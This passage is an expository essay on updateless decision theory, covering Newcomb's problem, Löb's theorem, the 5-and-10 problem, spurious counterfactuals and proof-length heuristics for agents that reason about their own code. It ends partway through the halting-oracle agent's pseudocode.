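# Updateless decision theory and whether agents can be modelled as formulas of arithmetic

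## What is updateless decision theory, and what logic do its models use?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. It says that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its own algorithm everywhere that algorithm appears. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started earlier that year. From 2010 onwards, Vladimir Slepnev, Vladimir Nesov, Benja Fallenstein and others tried to make the proposal exact. They studied agents that prove theorems about their own actions, modelling them first as programs and later as formulas of arithmetic. Their work draws on a puzzle that philosophers have debated since 1969 and on a few results in mathematical logic, most of them from 1931 to 1955.

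### Newcomb's problem

The puzzle is Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it through a mutual friend, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either nothing or $1 million. A player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, or left it empty if it expected the player to two-box.

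Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. One-boxers then average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends taking both boxes, because it judges an act by what the act causes. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is an alien, Omega, who has already set up the boxes and left when the agent chooses. Whether or not the million is there, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Kris Yotam's wiki, in *Newcomb's problem*, reports that 39.0% of philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

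The argument for two-boxing is a dominance argument, which means that two-boxing does better than one-boxing in every possible state of the world. Such arguments are safe when the state of the world has nothing to do with the choice, as the weather has nothing to do with whether someone packs an umbrella. This condition seems to hold in Newcomb's problem because the choice has no physical influence on the boxes, but whether it does depends on how the predictor works.

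If the player is a computer program and the predictor runs a copy of its source code, the copy and the player carry out the same computation on the same input, so they cannot give different answers. The case "I take both boxes and the million is there as well" would require one deterministic program to return two different outputs. No signal travels from the player's choice back to the predictor, so a theory that follows only such signals will miss the link between the two. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* compares this to two people entering the same sum on two calculators. Neither display causes the other, but we expect them to agree. On that account, the box is full because the algorithm one-boxes, and the player is one of the places where the algorithm runs.

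A defender of two-boxing can accept nearly all of this, including that programs that one-box earn more, and still argue that once the box is full, taking both would yield $1,000 more. That argument is somewhat persuasive if the predictor only reads faces. But if the predictor runs the player's code, the player cannot take both when the box is full, so the dispute becomes one about what it means to say that taking both "would" yield more.

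### From acts to algorithms

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code and an input X, which stands for all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output. It considers what follows if this algorithm returns Y rather than Z on input X, instead of what its action will cause. Dai wrote the post partly to fill a gap, because Yudkowsky had not published his related theory, timeless decision theory. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that it did not yet use the name "updateless".

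Some of the consequences are computational. Every program that calls the algorithm on X will receive Y, and we can trace what each of those programs does next. Other consequences are logical. A second program may differ from the algorithm in every line but always return the same output, so it will also return Y on X. A third may return only the first bit of the algorithm's output, so the choice of Y determines that bit. The physical universe is modelled as another program, a very large one that contains calls to the algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes one such call and the agent's own body makes another, so the choice of output affects both the prediction and the agent's action.

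Dai's full recipe runs as follows. The agent carries a list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … that it cares about, and a utility function U over their execution histories E₁, E₂, E₃, …. For each possible output Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over those histories. It then returns the Y that makes this sum largest:

Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩)

The theory is called "updateless" because Dai's agent does not update its probabilities on what it observes. A Bayesian agent that sees X rules out the worlds that do not fit X and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent keeps its weights fixed and ignores only the programs that its output on X cannot affect. The two methods often agree. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must give a probability of red before each draw, with a logarithmic score for accuracy. The outputs that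 maximise the average score over all possible orders of drawing include 3/8 after two reds. A Bayesian would give the same answer, since three of the eight remaining balls are red. In other problems the two methods differ. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* now defines the theory by the choice of a whole policy, a map from observations to actions, judged by the agent's prior beliefs.

Dai acknowledged two large gaps in his proposal. It doesn't explain how to translate real preferences into preferences about programs, or how to obtain the distribution P_Y, which requires the agent to form beliefs about what would follow from an output it may never give. Dai assigned the job of producing P_Y to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and assumed that it worked. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes the relevant problems as those in which the environment may depend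 on the logical fact of what the agent decides, in addition to the events that the agent physically causes. Proof is the established method for discovering logical facts, and Slepnev and Nesov replaced Dai's subroutine with a search for proofs.

### The world as a program that calls the agent

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, started from a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent, where the agent can read the source code of both. Call the world program U and the agent program A. U returns a utility, here a sum in dollars. A returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. With the numbering that Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, adopted, Newcomb's problem comes to a few lines:

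```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # the predictor runs A
    clear = 1000
    if A() == 1:                          # the agent itself runs A
        return opaque
    return opaque + clear
```

U calls A twice. The first call is the prediction and the second is the choice. The usual payoff table for Newcomb's problem has four cells: $1,000,000 and $0 for one-boxing, $1,001,000 and $1,000 for two-boxing. This program can reach only two of them, because A() has the same value on both lines. If that value is 1, U returns 1,000,000; if it is 2, U returns 1,000. Anyone can see this from the text of U without reading a line of A:

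A()=1 ⇒ U()=1000000
A()=2 ⇒ U()=1000

A statement of the form "A()=a ⇒ U()=u" is called an action-outcome implication, or a "moral argument" in early posts. The agent reads it as "if I do a, I get u". An agent that proved exactly these two implications and picked the action with the larger u would one-box.

A() takes no arguments, so its output depends only on its code, a point Nesov (2010) emphasized in *Controlling Constant Programs*. A() is a constant in the same sense as 7 × 8, even if no one has worked it out yet, and so is U(). The agent's task is to make U() as large as possible, although U() has no input that the agent could set. Nesov conceded that a control problem with no control variable looks meaningless.

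One could repair this by replacing both calls to A with a variable x and letting the agent maximise over x, but someone would first have to find every place where A occurs in the world. In the discussion under the 2011 post, a commenter insists that the agent must find its own copies, since nobody hands it the code of U already divided into A and everything else. The predictor might run a translation of A into another language, or an optimised version with no line in common. An agent that works with proofs can handle such a copy whenever its formal system proves that the world program containing it returns the same value as the plain one. This is the same class of logical consequences that Dai described, and it is the main reason to use proofs rather than substitution.

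### Arithmetic, codes and proofs

A proof needs a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check. Let S be the system in which the agent looks for proofs, and let S ⊢ P mean "S proves P". In most of the literature, S is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. PA has a few axioms for the successor operation ("+1"), addition and multiplication, plus induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of x+1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. For example, PA proves 2+2=4 by the steps 2+2 = (2+1)+1 = 3+1 = 4.

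Gödel numbering lets arithmetic refer to programs and proofs, which those axioms don't mention. It assigns a number to each symbol and then codes a string of symbols as a single number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* explains. In one simple coding, "0" gets 1 and "=" gets 2, and a string becomes the product of successive primes raised to the numbers of its symbols. The formula 0=0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. ⌜P⌝ stands for the number of P. Programs are strings as well, so "A()=1" abbreviates a sentence of arithmetic, roughly "some number codes a complete run of A that ends with output 1".

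Proofs are finite sequences of formulas, and a machine can check whether a given sequence really is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes how an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) captures that check: it holds when x codes a proof of the formula with number y. The provability predicate then amounts to "there is an x such that Prf(x, ⌜P⌝)", and logicians shorten it to □P. So □(2+2=4) is a true sentence about numbers, and PA proves it. Three properties of □, which Martin Löb isolated in 1955, carry almost all the later arguments:

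1. If PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P. (PA can verify any actual proof.)
2. PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). (Proofs of P → Q and of P combine into a proof of Q.)
3. PA ⊢ □P → □□P. (PA proves the first property for itself, sentence by sentence.)

The first property has no mirror image. If P has no proof in PA, it does not follow that PA proves ¬□P.

An agent that reasons about a world containing itself needs some way to refer to itself, which the diagonal lemma provides. For any property C expressible in arithmetic, there is a sentence D such that PA ⊢ D ↔ C(⌜D⌝). To construct D, let d(n) be the number of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in formula number n with the numeral for n. A machine can compute d, so PA can define it. Now let k be the number of the formula C(d(x)), and let D be the sentence C(d(k)), obtained by putting k for x. By the definition of d, d(k) is the number of D itself,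 so D holds exactly when C holds of D's own number. The best-known example is Gödel's sentence G, with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. People often read G as "I am not provable", but the encyclopedia advises some caution, since the lemma shows only that two sentences are equivalent, not that they have the same meaning.

Programmers know the same trick as quining, the writing of programs that contain their own source. This line of Python prints itself:

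```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole program, and the last command fills the template with its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem is the general result for programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" loosely for both techniques. They allow A to contain the code of U, even though U contains calls to A, without making the definition circular.

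### Soundness, consistency and Löb's theorem

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including false ones, so every sound system is consistent, but some consistent systems are not sound. Proofs about agents often depend on which property one assumes.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem lets us construct a system that is consistent but not sound. Let ⊥ stand for a falsehood such as 0=1, so that ¬□⊥ says that PA is consistent. The theorem shows that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. We can therefore add the axiom □⊥, "PA is inconsistent", without producing a contradiction. The resulting system is unsound because it proves the false statement that PA has a proof of 0=1. We can instead add the true axiom ¬□⊥, which gives a system that Barasz and colleagues call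 PA+1. It proves that PA is consistent but neither proves nor disproves its own consistency.

A corollary of the theorem is that PA never proves that any sentence is unprovable in PA. If PA proved ¬□P for even one P, it would also prove its own consistency, because PA can prove that an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including P. So an agent that reasons in PA can never prove that its search for a particular proof will fail.

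Löb's theorem goes further. Anybody who relies on PA accepts every instance of the principle □P → P (if P is provable, then P), but Löb showed that PA proves an instance only when it already proves P. The theorem is used in this form: if S ⊢ □P → P, then S ⊢ P.

The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives it, uses the three properties above and one application of the diagonal lemma. Assume PA ⊢ □P → P. The lemma yields a sentence B such that PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → P). Then:

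1. PA ⊢ □B → □(□B → P), from the equivalence by properties 1 and 2.
2. PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □P), from line 1 by property 2.
3. PA ⊢ □B → □□B, by property 3.
4. PA ⊢ □B → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ □B → P, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. PA ⊢ B, because line 5 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for B.
7. PA ⊢ □B, from line 6 by property 1.
8. PA ⊢ P, from lines 5 and 7.

The proof uses the assumption only once, at line 5. The second incompleteness theorem follows by taking P to be ⊥. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, which is the same statement, and so by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. The proof of Löb's theorem can also be formalized within PA, which gives PA ⊢ □(□P → P) → □P. That formula is the characteristic axiom of provability logic, the modal logic in which the box means "provable in PA".

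Löb's theorem can have surprising consequences for programs that reason about themselves. Suppose a program B goes through all the proofs of PA in order, returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof that B()=1, and runs for ever if it never finds one. B returns 1, although it may seem just as coherent that no such proof exists and B never stops. The code of B guarantees that if a proof of "B()=1" exists, then B()=1. PA can prove this, so PA ⊢ □(B()=1) → B()=1. By Löb's theorem PA ⊢ B()=1, so B finds a proof and stops. The argument doesn't depend on whether returning 1 is a good choice. Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability, those H with PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, and Löb's theorem shows that every such H is provable.

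### Programs that halt

If a program without arguments halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does. The proof lists the steps of the run in order and shows that each follows the machine's rules, as Slepnev (2011), in *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, and the comments under it point out. The proof is a few lines long for a program that adds 2 and 3 and returns the sum, and enormous for one that runs for a year, but PA puts no limit on length. Much weaker systems than PA can do the same.

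There is no such guarantee for programs that never finish. If PA is consistent, a program that searches PA's theorems for 0=1 will run forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove that it will.

No ordinary program can decide for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing argued that one could write a program that consults the supposed decider about itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Logicians therefore sometimes imagine a halting oracle, a device that gives the right answer. A provability oracle likewise tells whether a given sentence has a proof in S. Slepnev's post shows that, for PA, the two are equally strong. With a halting oracle, one learns whether P is provable by asking whether a program that searches for a proof of P ever stops. With a provability oracle, one learns whether a program T halts by asking whether PA proves that it halts.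 If T halts, a step-by-step proof exists, so the answer is yes. Conversely, a yes means that T halts, provided that PA proves no false statements of this kind. This condition requires some soundness, as commenters on the post rightly insisted. For the consistent but unsound system PA plus □⊥, a provability oracle would wrongly report that the search for a proof of 0=1 succeeds.

A program can enumerate the proofs of any formal system, so the same halting oracle can also determine what is provable in far stronger theories, such as the standard axioms of set theory. Slepnev and Nesov's 2011 agent used such an oracle to check whether an action-outcome implication has a proof of any length.

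Suppose A is an ordinary program, with no oracle, and returns 1 in Newcomb's problem. Then PA proves A()=1 by listing the steps of A's run, and so also proves that A() is not 2. The implication A()=2 ⇒ U()=1000 was meant to express what the agent would get by taking both boxes. But in logic an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so PA proves not only this implication but also A()=2 ⇒ U()=0 and A()=2 ⇒ U()=5000000, even though the text of U supports only the first. Benson-Tilsen makes the general point that logical implication need not match what people mean by "if the algorithm were to output a, utility u would result".

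An agent that stands outside its world does not have this difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei, who can act on his universe from outside and watch what happens, and Emmy, who is part of hers. For Alexei, "if I did otherwise" means giving the universe a different input. Emmy has no such input to vary. Her choice is the value of a computation, A(), inside the world, and her code already determines that value and everything that depends on it. To compare her options before she acts, she still has to attach an outcome to each one, including those she will not take, so she needs a meaning for "if I did otherwise" that works even though the value of A() is already determined.

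## How can a valid proof lead an agent to the worse choice?

Slepnev's 2010 agent reads "if I did otherwise" as a plain logical implication. It searches S for proofs of statements of the form A()=a ⇒ U()=u and ignores any proof longer than a fixed limit N. Then it returns the action with the best result it found:

```
def A():
    found = every pair (a, u) for which S proves "A()=a ⇒ U()=u"
            in at most N symbols
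    return the a that goes with the largest u in found
```

An ordinary computer could run this program, but too slowly to be practical. The program always stops, because only finitely many proofs fit under the limit. It also doesn't call itself endlessly, because it reads its own code as text instead of running it. In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev suggests that the agent might return a random action or zero if the search finds nothing.

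This agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and one of Slepnev's readers explained why. Assume that S is sound and N is large enough. Let x be the action that A returns and y the other one. Since A()=x is true, S can prove only the actual result for x. Now suppose S proved two different results for y. U() has only one value, so S could combine the two proofs into a proof of A()≠y. From there it could prove A()=y ⇒ U()=u for any u, including one much higher than the result for x. The agent would have found that implication and returned y, but by assumption it returned x. So S proves only one result for each action within the limit. S can prove from the text of U that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

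The agent cannot make this argument itself. To conclude "I will one-box", it would have to rule out a further proof that two-boxing yields, say, a billion dollars. That amounts to assuming that S is consistent, and S cannot prove its own consistency. S can prove A()=1 by listing every step of A's run, but the run includes the whole search, so that proof is far too long for the search to find. The agent therefore considers both options without discovering that one of them is impossible.

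### The wrong kind of "if"

The reader's argument relies on a fact about action-outcome implications that comes up again and again in this literature. For a given action a, there are two cases:

- S proves A()≠a. Then it proves A()=a ⇒ U()=u for every u.
- S does not prove A()≠a. Then it proves A()=a ⇒ U()=u for at most one u.

In the first case the implications carry no information about the action. A spurious counterfactual is an implication that S can prove only because its "if" part is provably false. Soundness doesn't rule out spurious counterfactuals, because they are true. For example, A()=2 ⇒ U()=0 holds whenever the agent doesn't do 2. A commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (March 2012) at first assumed that soundness would rule them out.

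True statements can also mislead an agent that estimates probabilities instead of looking for proofs. A reader of the 2010 post imagined a world where action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and an "evil" estimator that gives 99% probability to both A()=1 ⇒ U()=1 and A()=2 ⇒ U()=5. An agent that trusts the estimator takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent doesn't take action 1, so the estimator would score well on accuracy. Slepnev replied that the distinction between truth and provability seemed to be the heart of decision theory.

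Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls logically impossible suppositions "counterpossibles". An example is supposing that an agent takes an action its code rules out. People handle counterpossibles easily. As *Embedded Agency* points out, someone who knows they will take a ten-dollar bill over a five may find it absurd to imagine taking the five ("I'd have to be blind!"), but they still take the ten. Their absurd belief does no harm because it is about the worse option, whereas a formal agent can end up with an absurd belief about the better one.

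### The 5-and-10 problem

The standard example is about as simple as a decision can be. The agent may take $5 or $10, and U returns the amount it takes:

A()=5 ⇒ U()=5
A()=10 ⇒ U()=10

Both implications have short proofs from the text of U. The danger is that the agent will settle on another implication about the ten before it reaches the second one.

Benson-Tilsen works with an agent that has a provability oracle, so proof length doesn't matter to it. For each action the agent has a list of possible utilities. It goes down the list asking whether PA proves that the action leads to that utility, records the first one that gets a yes, and moves on to the next action. At the end it takes the action with the highest recorded utility. Suppose the list for action 5 starts with 5 and the list for action 10 starts with 0. Then the following derivation goes through, using the properties of □ and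 Löb's theorem:

1. PA ⊢ A()=5 ⇒ U()=5, from the text of U.
2. PA ⊢ □(A()=5 ⇒ U()=5), because PA can verify the proof in line 1.
3. (∗) PA ⊢ the agent records 5 for action 5.
4. PA ⊢ □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10), because A has only one output.
5. PA ⊢ □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 ⇒ U()=0), because a false "if" part makes any implication true.
6. (∗) PA ⊢ □(A()=5) → the agent records 0 for action 10.
7. PA ⊢ □(A()=5) → A()=5, from lines 3 and 6, because the agent prefers 5 to 0.
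8. PA ⊢ A()=5, from line 7 by Löb's theorem.

Up to line 7, the argument shows only that if there were a proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent would take it. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes the $5. Since PA is sound, the agent does take it.

The two starred lines infer from "a proof exists" that "the agent finds this proof and acts on it". That inference requires PA to prove the order in which the agent searches. In line 6, an inconsistent or merely self-defeating agent might have proofs of both A()=10 ⇒ U()=0 and A()=10 ⇒ U()=10, and the proof of A()=10 ⇒ U()=0 matters only if the agent finds it before the other. The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* attributes much of the puzzle to people saying "the agent proves P" both when a proof of P merely exists and when a particular search finds one.

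A mirror-image argument that the agent takes the $10 fails. If it worked, PA would prove both A()=5 and A()=10, which is a contradiction. Lines 4 and 5 do carry over, because if PA proves A()=10, it also proves A()≠5, and so it proves A()=5 ⇒ U()=0. But both starred lines fail. The agent doesn't record 0 for the five, because its list for the five starts with 5, and the check for 5 always succeeds. Nor can PA show that the agent records 10 for the ten. The agent reaches 10 on its list for the ten only if PA has no proof of A()=10 ⇒ U()=0, and PA never proves that anything is unprovable.

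So the agent takes the worse bill because of the order of the lists. If the list for action 10 began with 10, the same agent would take the ten. Benson-Tilsen shows that trying the highest utilities first is the only order that works whatever the payoffs. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule ("if S proves that I will not do a, do a at once").

In *Embedded Agency*, the asymmetry is in the agent's code instead. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the five leads to x and taking the ten leads to y, with x greater than y. It takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". A proof of P would make the agent take the five, which would make P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the five. A commenter on *Decision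 Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), the online version of the same material, pointed out that no matching argument works for the ten, because the agent takes the five if a certain proof exists but takes the ten only if it finds no such proof.

Another commenter there objected that this agent makes no mistake, because it was programmed only to return 5 on finding a certain kind of proof, not to maximise utility. Demski granted that the agent doesn't compute a maximum wrongly. The complaint is about the design, which would look reasonable to anyone who hadn't thought about spurious proofs, and Demski recalled that someone had once seriously proposed something like it. The programmer's intention was sound, and the code matched it except in the meaning of "if".

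### Why only pessimistic errors survive

A spurious implication can lead an agent to reject a good action, but it can't lead the agent to choose a bad one by overstating the payoff. Suppose S proved A()=5 ⇒ U()=1000 and the agent took the five because of it. The agent would get 5, so S would have proved something false, which can't happen if S is sound. But if S proves an implication that makes the ten look worthless, the agent doesn't take the ten, so nothing contradicts the implication.

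Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, uses this point to distinguish agents that can make the mistake from agents that can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed a rule under which an agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves some fixed goal. Suppose the goal is a utility of at least 7. To take the five, the agent would have to prove A()=5 ⇒ U()≥7, but taking it would make that statement false, so a sound system can't prove it. The rule relies only on an implication about the action the agent takes, whereas Slepnev's agent also relies on implications about the actions it rejects, because it has to compare them.

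The problem remains even if the agent doesn't try to find the best action. Fallenstein considers a "meliorizer", an agent that has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action does better. Suppose the fallback is to take the ten. If the agent proves A()=5 ⇒ U()=5 and A()=10 ⇒ U()=1, it switches to the five, which makes the second implication true because A()=10 is then false. Any comparison between an action the agent takes and one it doesn't has this weakness.

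### A proof that makes itself true

It was still an open question whether a concrete agent, given a valid proof, would act on it and do worse. Fallenstein first raised the worry, and Nesov and another LessWrong user, orthonormal, wanted it made formal. Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, supplied the example. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) separates the agent from the program that finds its proofs.

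The agent A receives a proof P as its input. If P is a valid proof that some action is best, A takes that action. Otherwise A solves the problem by its own means, which may be as clever as one likes. A first attempt would have P prove something about A(P), but then P would have to contain a statement that mentions all of P, and a proof can't be long enough to contain itself. So Slepnev adds a program Q that produces the proof, and the proof talks about A(Q()) instead:

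```
def U():
    action = A(Q())          # the agent receives Q's proof
    if action == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def A(P):
    if P validly proves, for some a and u, that
       "A(Q())=a ⇒ U()=u, and A(Q())≠a ⇒ U()≤u":
        return a
    else:
        solve the problem by other means
```

Action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays 10. Let X be this statement:

A(Q())=1 ⇒ U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 ⇒ U()≤5

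In words, action 1 yields 5 and no alternative yields more. The second half looks plainly wrong, since the text of U promises 10 for every alternative. Now let Q be the program that goes through all proofs one by one until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof. X mentions Q and Q mentions X, which is possible by quining. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q examines every proof in turn, so it finds one and returns it.
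2. A checks the proof. It is valid and has the required form, with a=1 and u=5, so A returns 1.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of X true.
4. The second half of X is true as well, because A(Q())≠1 is false.
5. So if X is provable, then X. This reasoning uses nothing but the code of the three programs, and S can carry it out: S ⊢ □X → X.
6. By Löb's theorem, S ⊢ X.

Since X has a proof, Q finds it, so A returns 1 and U returns 5. A never runs the branch that contains its own reasoning.

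A would find no error however strictly it checked the proof, and S can be sound. X is true because A acts on the proof. If A had rejected the proof and taken action 2, the second half of X would have been false, and a sound S could not have proved X.

S also proves the desired statement, A(Q())=2 ⇒ U()=10 and A(Q())≠2 ⇒ U()≤10, which follows directly from the text of U. If Q had returned a proof of that, A would have taken action 2 and received 10. In a comment under the post, Nesov blames Q's selectiveness. An ordinary search accepts any proof of the right form, while Q skips the natural ones and accepts only a proof of X. Q's search still ends because the agent acts on whatever proof Q returns, so a proof of X would make X true, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for the proof to exist.

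Slepnev (cousin_it) concludes that Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" needs more than a guarantee of validity, because Q never makes a mistake and can still lead the agent to the worse action. As described, Q is also very slow, because it enumerates proofs in order, which takes exponential time. Slepnev asked whether a faster version could write the self-referential proof down directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem, and a commenter sketched how that might work.

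### The same failure by accident

Nobody would build Q on purpose, except to attack an agent, but Slepnev worried that an innocent design choice might produce a badly behaved proof finder. Suppose the "else" branch of U runs a long, complicated computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best then becomes long, because it must trace that computation to its end. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it shows that the agent takes action 1, which means the branch never runs and the proof can skip it.

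A proof finder might reasonably save time by first considering the actions likely to have shorter proofs, but here that order favours the spurious proof. *Embedded Agency* describes the same effect in the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that starts with short proofs takes the ten if U is simple. But if we replace U with a provably equivalent program that is harder to predict, the shortest proof bypasses the complicated part and is spurious.

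Testing the agent's behaviour may not reveal the failure. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, action 1 would be the right choice, and the agent might choose it because of the spurious proof.

This is a plausibility argument, so it is weaker than the proof about Q. In the comments, orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world in which an agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest, and acts on the first one of the right form, provably gets the wrong one. Slepnev didn't know. gRR tried several constructions, and Slepnev's objections to them show the difficulty. To apply Löb's theorem, S must prove that a proof of the misleading statement would make that statement true. This is easy with Q, because Q looks for only one statement. An agent that accepts any suitable proof might find a different one earlier and do something else, and S can't rule this out without assuming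 its own consistency. The starred lines of the 5-and-10 derivation depend on the same kind of knowledge.

### Trusting the shortest proof

Even so, in the simple worlds the natural implication has a short proof from the text of U, while proving a spurious one requires reasoning about the agent's own behaviour. This suggests a repair: if S proves conflicting implications about the same action, the agent trusts the one with the shortest proof.

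Nesov saw a flaw in the plain version of this rule. If one implication has a proof of 1,000 symbols and another has a proof of 1,010, the difference is too small to mean anything. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits*, published five days before the example with Q, therefore makes the agent enforce a wide gap between proof lengths. The agent searches until it has proved an implication for every action, and notes the length L of the longest proof. It then looks for proofs of A()≠a shorter than 10^L. If it finds one, it does a at once, which is the chicken rule with a limit on length. Otherwise it takes the action with the best result.

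Suppose action 1 pays 5, action 2 pays 10, and the agent first finds a spurious proof that action 2 pays 0. The proof has to include the statement it proves, so L is probably at least the length of U's source code. A search up to 10^L is then long enough to find the natural proof that action 2 pays 10. Together, the two proofs give A()≠2, so the agent takes action 2, and S has proved something false. A sound S proves nothing false, so the agent never finds the spurious proof.

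The guarantee covers only worlds in which the natural proof isn't too much longer than the spurious one. Slepnev said that the agent will fail where spurious proofs are exponentially shorter, and he expected that somebody could construct such a world, though he hadn't found one. The guarantee also depends on how the programmer wrote U, since another program that returns the same value may need much longer proofs. Slepnev didn't mind this, because any two programs that return the same number are "logically equivalent" in this sense, and one wouldn't want to treat them all as the same decision problem.

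Scott Garrabrant later put forward a more general idea, which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and which its participants called the "trolljecture". Roughly, if φ → ψ has a short proof and φ → ¬ψ has only a much longer one, or none, then ψ is what would really happen if φ were true. Sam Eisenstat refuted it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* with this world and agent:

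```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0     # here A() is 1

def A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A()=1 ⇒ U()=10" else 2
```

PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=0. In a slightly shortened form, the proof goes like this. Work inside PA, and suppose that A()=1 and U() is not 0. Then:

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise U would have returned 0.
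2. The agent's search succeeded, because otherwise it would have returned 2. So □(A()=1 ⇒ U()=10).
3. PA can verify that the search succeeded, and so it can prove what the agent does: □(A()=1).
4. From lines 2 and 3, □(U()=10).
5. U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

If A()=1, then U()=0. PA does not prove the alternative, A()=1 ⇒ U()=10, because there are models of PA in which PA counts as inconsistent, and in those the agent's search succeeds, so it takes action 1 and gets 0. In reality the search fails, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Any measure of proof length favors the wrong implication, because the right one has no proof.

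To answer the objection that the comparison is unfair when only one side has a proof, Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length n. The proof of A()=1 ⇒ U()=0 still works, and its length grows only like log n, roughly the number of digits in n. PA now also proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=10, because a proof can trace the agent's computation, show that it returns 2 and conclude that A()=1 is false. But that proof must be longer than n, because the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1. The rule "trust the shortest proof" therefore picks the wrong implication, and the gap between the proof lengths can be made as large as one likes by increasing n. The second implication sounds right, but PA proves it only because A()=1 is false.

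Another MIRI workshop produced a revised conjecture, which uses proof length to measure a kind of distance between statements. Eisenstat found a counterexample to that one too, according to an update at the top of *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*.

In the version without a length limit, PA doesn't prove A()≠1, so A()=1 ⇒ U()=0 is not a spurious counterfactual in the strict sense. Eisenstat argues that the proof of this implication runs causally backwards. Line 2 infers from the action that the search succeeded, although the search causes the action. The inference is valid, but it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1. In a causal diagram, we answer such a question by cutting the links between the action and its causes, then following only the effects. Eisenstat concludes that logic does not yet have a good counterpart to that cut.

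## How does an agent with a halting oracle decide?

Comparing proofs by length did not reliably separate natural implications from spurious ones. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev posted in December 2011, instead describes an agent that considers proofs of any length. One extra rule in the agent's code prevents S from proving spurious implications, provided S is sound. Slepnev credits the basic idea to Nesov as well.

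Slepnev disliked the 2010 agent's limit N because nothing in the world program determines its value. Removing the limit wouldn't help, because an unlimited search may still reach a spurious implication first.

### The three steps

Both U and A can now call a halting oracle, and A can read the source code of both programs. A uses the oracle only to find out what S proves:

```
def A():
    for each action a:                      # step 1: the chicken rule
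        if S proves "A()≠a":
            return a
    for each action a:                      # step 2: one implication each
        find some u for which S proves "A()=a ⇒ U()=u"
        if there is no such u, give up
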